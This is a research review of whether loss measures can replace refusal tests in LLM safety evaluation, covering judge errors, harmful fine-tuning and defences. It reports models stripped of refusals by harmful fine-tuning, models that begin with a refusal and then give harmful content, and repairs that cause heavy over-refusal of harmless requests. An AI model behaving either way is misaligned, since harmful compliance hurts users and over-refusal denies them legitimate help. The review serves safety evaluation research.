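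## Checking loss against refusals when the refusal test is itself uncertain

The judge that labels the answers in a refusal test makes mistakes, although the comparisons so far have used that test as the standard for evaluating loss. The refusal test may therefore be wrong when the two measures disagree, and both may be wrong even if they agree.

### One-word answers that a judge calls unsafe

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, of the National Research Council Canada, examined how much a safety test's result depends on how researchers run it. They fine-tuned four fairly small chat models, two Llama and two Qwen, on each of five harmless datasets under four training settings. They tested each model after each of five passes over the data, for a total of 400 checkpoints. Each checkpoint answered 1,840 harmful requests from four sources, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers safe or unsafe.

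The very short replies mentioned earlier came from models trained on two of these datasets. ARC trains a model to answer science questions with a letter, and BoolQ trains it to answer "true" or "false". In one example, the user claimed to have killed a friend and asked how to destroy the evidence. A Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard labelled this unsafe. Llama Guard gave the same label to the original model's answer, which began with a refusal and then offered cleaning tips.

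The table shows the harmful-response rate before fine-tuning and at the checkpoint with the best accuracy on each task.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ARC | After BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

For Qwen3-4B, ARC seems to have nearly doubled the rate of harm and BoolQ seems to have cut it by four-fifths, though neither dataset is about safety. Much of the difference probably comes from how Llama Guard classifies answers that are only a letter or only "true" or "false".

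The same error can make a defence look more effective than it is. SafeLoRA, which adjusts weight changes that might damage safety, lowered Qwen3-4B's rate after ARC from 48.7% to as little as 4.5%. Some of that drop may have occurred only because the model went back to writing sentences.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of a model's answers alongside their safety. This helps check the refusal test, because when perplexity is high, the answers may be incoherent and the judge's labels unreliable.

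### Different benchmarks and judges, different conclusions

Refusal tests can give conflicting results even when a model's answers are coherent. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on BeaverTails-Intent. A researcher using only one of these tests would have reported that the training improved safety or that it weakened it, depending on the test. The requests may explain part of the conflict. GPT-4o chose the 500 requests in BeaverTails-Intent for their harmful intent, and its classifications agreed with a manual check on only 78 of 100 prompts.

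Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared two judges on models trained on Alpaca, whose answers are ordinary prose. Llama Guard measured harmfulness and the SORRY-Bench judge measured compliance. Compliance was generally higher, because some answers engaged with a request without being harmful. The two rates were more strongly correlated in larger models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that smaller models write less coherent answers, which the judges classify less reliably.

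For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the harmfulness and compliance rates often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth passes, harmfulness fell while compliance rose overall, so a loss that perfectly tracked one judge's rate over that period would have failed to track the other's.

Measured harmfulness also depended on when the model was tested. It generally rose during the first two passes and fell later, so a researcher who tested only the final checkpoint would have missed the peak.

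### Safe answers that are not refusals

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, searched for explicit refusal phrases in 91,090 answers to harmful requests and had Llama Guard rate the same answers as safe or unsafe. The two labels disagreed on 9,653 answers (10.6%). About 8,900 of these (92%) contained no refusal phrase, but Llama Guard rated them safe. The other 770 or so contained a refusal phrase, but Llama Guard rated them unsafe. Lee and colleagues therefore never calculate a refusal rate by subtracting the unsafe rate from 100%.

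An error rate of 10.6% is a problem because it doesn't affect every model equally. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples, once with every layer trainable and once with the lower layers frozen. Explicit refusals almost disappeared in both cases, but in all six models Llama Guard rated fewer answers unsafe when the lower layers were frozen. For OLMo-2-13B, the unsafe rate fell from 89–95% to 23–63%, depending on the training run.

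Freezing changed how the models avoided harm. Across the six models, the share of answers that were safe without being refusals rose from 7% to 30%. Of these 535 answers, two-thirds contained a legal or ethical warning and only one was degenerate text. Freezing therefore partly succeeded in preventing harmful answers, although it failed to preserve refusals.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between two defences. One produced the least harmful content according to OpenAI's moderation score, and the other kept the highest refusal rate, 50%. The study used ten prompts and one training run per method, so the 50% represents five refusals, and the paper presents the split as a pattern to investigate.

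Given these results, researchers should compare refusal loss with labels for refusal, and compliance loss with labels for harm.

### What judge errors do to a correlation

Random errors in either measure make a correlation look weaker than it is. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of loss × reliability of refusal rate)

where reliability is the share of the variation between checkpoints that is real and not measurement error. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.90, the reliability of the loss is 0.95 and the reliability of the refusal rate is 0.60. The observed correlation is then 0.90 × √(0.95 × 0.60), or 0.68. A researcher could wrongly blame the loss for noise that came from the judge.

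The formula works only if the errors are unrelated to what the researcher is measuring. One-word answers break this condition because the judge's errors rise with perplexity, which makes the agreement look stronger than it is. Testing more requests would reduce random error but not this bias.

### The case for measuring probabilities

A measure based on the model's probabilities avoids several of these problems. The same weights give essentially the same loss on the same text, while sampled answers vary. The measure also doesn't require anyone to decide whether an apology followed by half an answer counts as a refusal. And, as with floor effects, a probability can reveal a change before any sampled answer shows it.

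*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* provides some evidence from an experiment that fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics mixed with harmful examples and tracked the model's confidence in the tokens that matter for safety. Confidence on harmful requests fell steadily during training, and the share of safe answers followed a similar path. This supports using confidence to track safety, but it does not show that confidence fell first.

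*Safety Offset Learning* also provides only indirect evidence for early warning. It compared two wordings of a request given to one model and found that a refusal sentence became far more likely without appearing in any answer. A developer would need to see the same result between successive checkpoints of a model whose refusals later changed.

### The probability of opening with a refusal

Arditi and colleagues' quick proxy for refusal scores only the first token of an answer. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* scores 22 longer openings that its researchers reviewed by hand. For each harmful request, they multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each opening and added up the results. The total estimates how often the model would begin with one of those refusals, and it avoids the dilution in the 100-token example.

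The researchers fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples. The probability of a refusal opening fell from 0.52–0.92, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07. The average rate of harmful responses on three tests of malicious coding rose from 52.0% to 95.1%. For a change this large, the probability and the models' behaviour clearly agreed.

They then repeated the fine-tuning with a defence that keeps the model's first-token probabilities close to the original and trains the model to complete a full refusal. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B show where the agreement ends. The last column averages the three published rates.

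| Version of the model | Refusal-opening probability | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 21.5% |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 0.05 | 95.8% |
| After harmful fine-tuning with the defence | 0.59 | 14.6% |

The defended model was less likely than the original to open with one of the 22 refusals, but it gave fewer harmful answers. Ranking the two by this probability would have wrongly rated the original as safer. The probabilities and the answers came from different sets of requests, which could explain some of this mismatch. The defence also trains the model to finish its refusals, which the opening probability does not measure.

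Finishing a refusal is a serious weakness. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on a different harmful dataset and grouped 110 requests by how likely the model was to start with a refusal.

| Probability of starting with a refusal | Requests | Began with a refusal, then gave harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

Refusals with a higher probability were followed by harmful text less often, but even those with the highest probability usually were. This result comes from one model after one kind of fine-tuning, and the numbers are small, but a second experiment supports it. When the defence supervised only the first token of the refusal, the average harmful-response rate across the five models was 61.7%, compared with 23.1% when it supervised the whole sentence.

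The list of openings is also a kind of judge. Like a list used on finished answers, it depends on someone having thought of the right phrases, and it would miss the warnings that Lee and colleagues found.

The measure is even harder to apply to diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of an answer over repeated steps instead of writing from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports that refusal tokens often gained probability during runs that ended in unsafe answers, but that the refusal signal lasted much longer in runs that ended safely. A single reading of the refusal probability could therefore be misleading, and a researcher would need to follow it throughout the run.

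### Harmful answers behind a sampled refusal

A refusal test that takes one answer per request does not measure the other answers the model might have given. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, estimate how likely those are to be harmful. Their method, bounded continuation analysis, follows the most likely ways an answer could begin, uses a judge to label where each one leads, and adds up the probability of the harmful ones.

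They tested four chat models on 100 harmful requests. When the software always chose the most probable token, none of the models gave a harmful answer. The estimated harmful probabilities were nevertheless very different:

| Model | Harmful answers when always taking the most probable token | Estimated harmful probability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0% | 0.004 |
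| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0% | 0.004 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0% | 0.211 |

A difference of this size matters to users. Ten sampled answers to a request will include at least one harmful answer about 91% of the time if each has a 0.211 chance of being harmful, and about 2% of the time if that chance is 0.002.

Kapoor and colleagues checked the estimates against behaviour by sampling 100 answers to each of 540 prompts per model and labelling them with a different judge. The rank correlation between the estimated probability and the share of harmful answers ranged from 0.53 for Llama to 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B. It remained positive after they allowed for differences in how easy the requests and wordings were to exploit. This is better evidence than there is for most of the losses in earlier sections, because it compares a probability directly with the same model's behaviour on the same prompts.

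The method still depends on the judge, which it applies to fragments only a few tokens long. A fragment that short can look like a refusal even if the answer later turns harmful. The method also ignores unlikely openings, so it can miss rare harmful answers. At a probability of 0.211, ordinary repeated sampling would have found the problem too, so the analysis is most useful for choosing which requests to test further.

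### Refusals in chat and actions with tools

Many models can now call tools, which are functions that take actions such as sending a payment, opening a medical record or changing a grade. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that refuses a request in chat also refuses to carry it out with tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appeared in a chat version without tools and in two versions with tools, one ordinary and one that put pressure on the model.

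The table covers 384 harmful requests per model. Its last column counts only requests that the model had refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Of those, followed by an unsafe tool call in the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

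Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go on to make an unsafe call. The chat refusal rate was therefore a poor guide to which model would act more safely. Adding a safety reminder to neutral instructions reduced Qwen's rate of unsafe calls from 63% to 39% and Gemma's from 25% to 3%.

Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model seems to have avoided harm mainly by using tools less often. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of harmless requests.

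Gupta and colleagues judged the tool calls using 20 fixed rules instead of a language model. The rules covered problems such as a missing authorisation or a request for protected data. They flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs, which is far too few to explain the gap. But the tool prompts also differed from the chat prompts in wording, because they named the tools to use, and this could account for some of the gap.

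Even if a loss measured on chat refusals matched the chat refusal rate exactly, it might not predict what a model does when it has tools. For a model with tools, researchers would need to compare the loss with the model's actions.

### A design for testing whether loss can replace refusals

A convincing test would measure loss and behaviour on the same subjects while the model changes in many different ways. The following design would do this:

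1. Choose several content domains, such as sexual material, weapons and fraud. For each, collect documents, harmful requests, harmful answers and several kinds of refusal, so that document loss, compliance loss and refusal loss all concern the same subject.
2. Change the model in several ways, including benign fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning, removal of knowledge and further safety training. Repeat each with several random seeds and save checkpoints throughout, since safety can fall and then recover.
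3. Sample several answers per request. Screen out incoherent ones and report how many there are, then have one judge label refusals and another label harm. Ask people to label a sample of the answers, including many on which the judges conflict.
4. Add harmless requests from the same domains to measure over-refusal.
5. Use some kinds of change to choose a warning threshold for the loss, then test that threshold on kinds of change that played no part in choosing it.
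6. Compare loss with behaviour separately in each domain.

Separate comparisons matter because domains differ in both loss and refusal rate for reasons unrelated to any change in safety. In this invented example, training raises compliance loss in both domains while refusals fall:

| Checkpoint | Weapons: compliance loss | Weapons: refusal rate | Sexual material: compliance loss | Sexual material: refusal rate |
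|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 98% | 1.0 | 68% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 96% | 1.1 | 66% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 94% | 1.2 | 64% |
| 4 | 2.3 | 92% | 1.3 | 62% |

The correlation between loss and refusals is −1 in each domain, so a developer who used the loss to predict whether refusals had risen or fallen within a domain would be wrong every time. Pooling all eight pairs of numbers hides this, because the pooled correlation is 0.93, which looks like strong support for the loss.

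Testing on new kinds of change is just as important. Lee and colleagues built another warning signal that takes little compute. It is based on how widely a weight change is spread, and they set its threshold using 75 harmless fine-tunes of one model. When they applied it to 14 cases in which a method for restoring refusals had failed, it flagged only three. A loss threshold that works for benign fine-tuning could likewise fail on harmful fine-tuning.

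One repair that Lee and colleagues tested brought refusals of harmful requests to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of harmless ones. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests can also move in opposite directions. After the harmful fine-tuning in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, the undefended models refused an average of 59% of valid harmless requests while answering nearly all the harmful ones.

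Using loss alone would be reasonable if the threshold caught almost every serious fall in safety, in every domain and under both judges, including falls caused by kinds of change that were not used to set it. It would also need to raise few false alarms and do better than loss on general text, which would otherwise be an equally good warning. To show with 95% confidence that the loss misses fewer than 5% of unsafe models, researchers would need to test 59 unsafe models from independent training runs and find no misses, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

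If the threshold passed only for a narrower set of changes, such as benign fine-tuning of one family of models, a developer could rely on it for those changes and run refusal tests after any others. If it caught most failures but not nearly all, it could still help the developer decide which checkpoints to test first.
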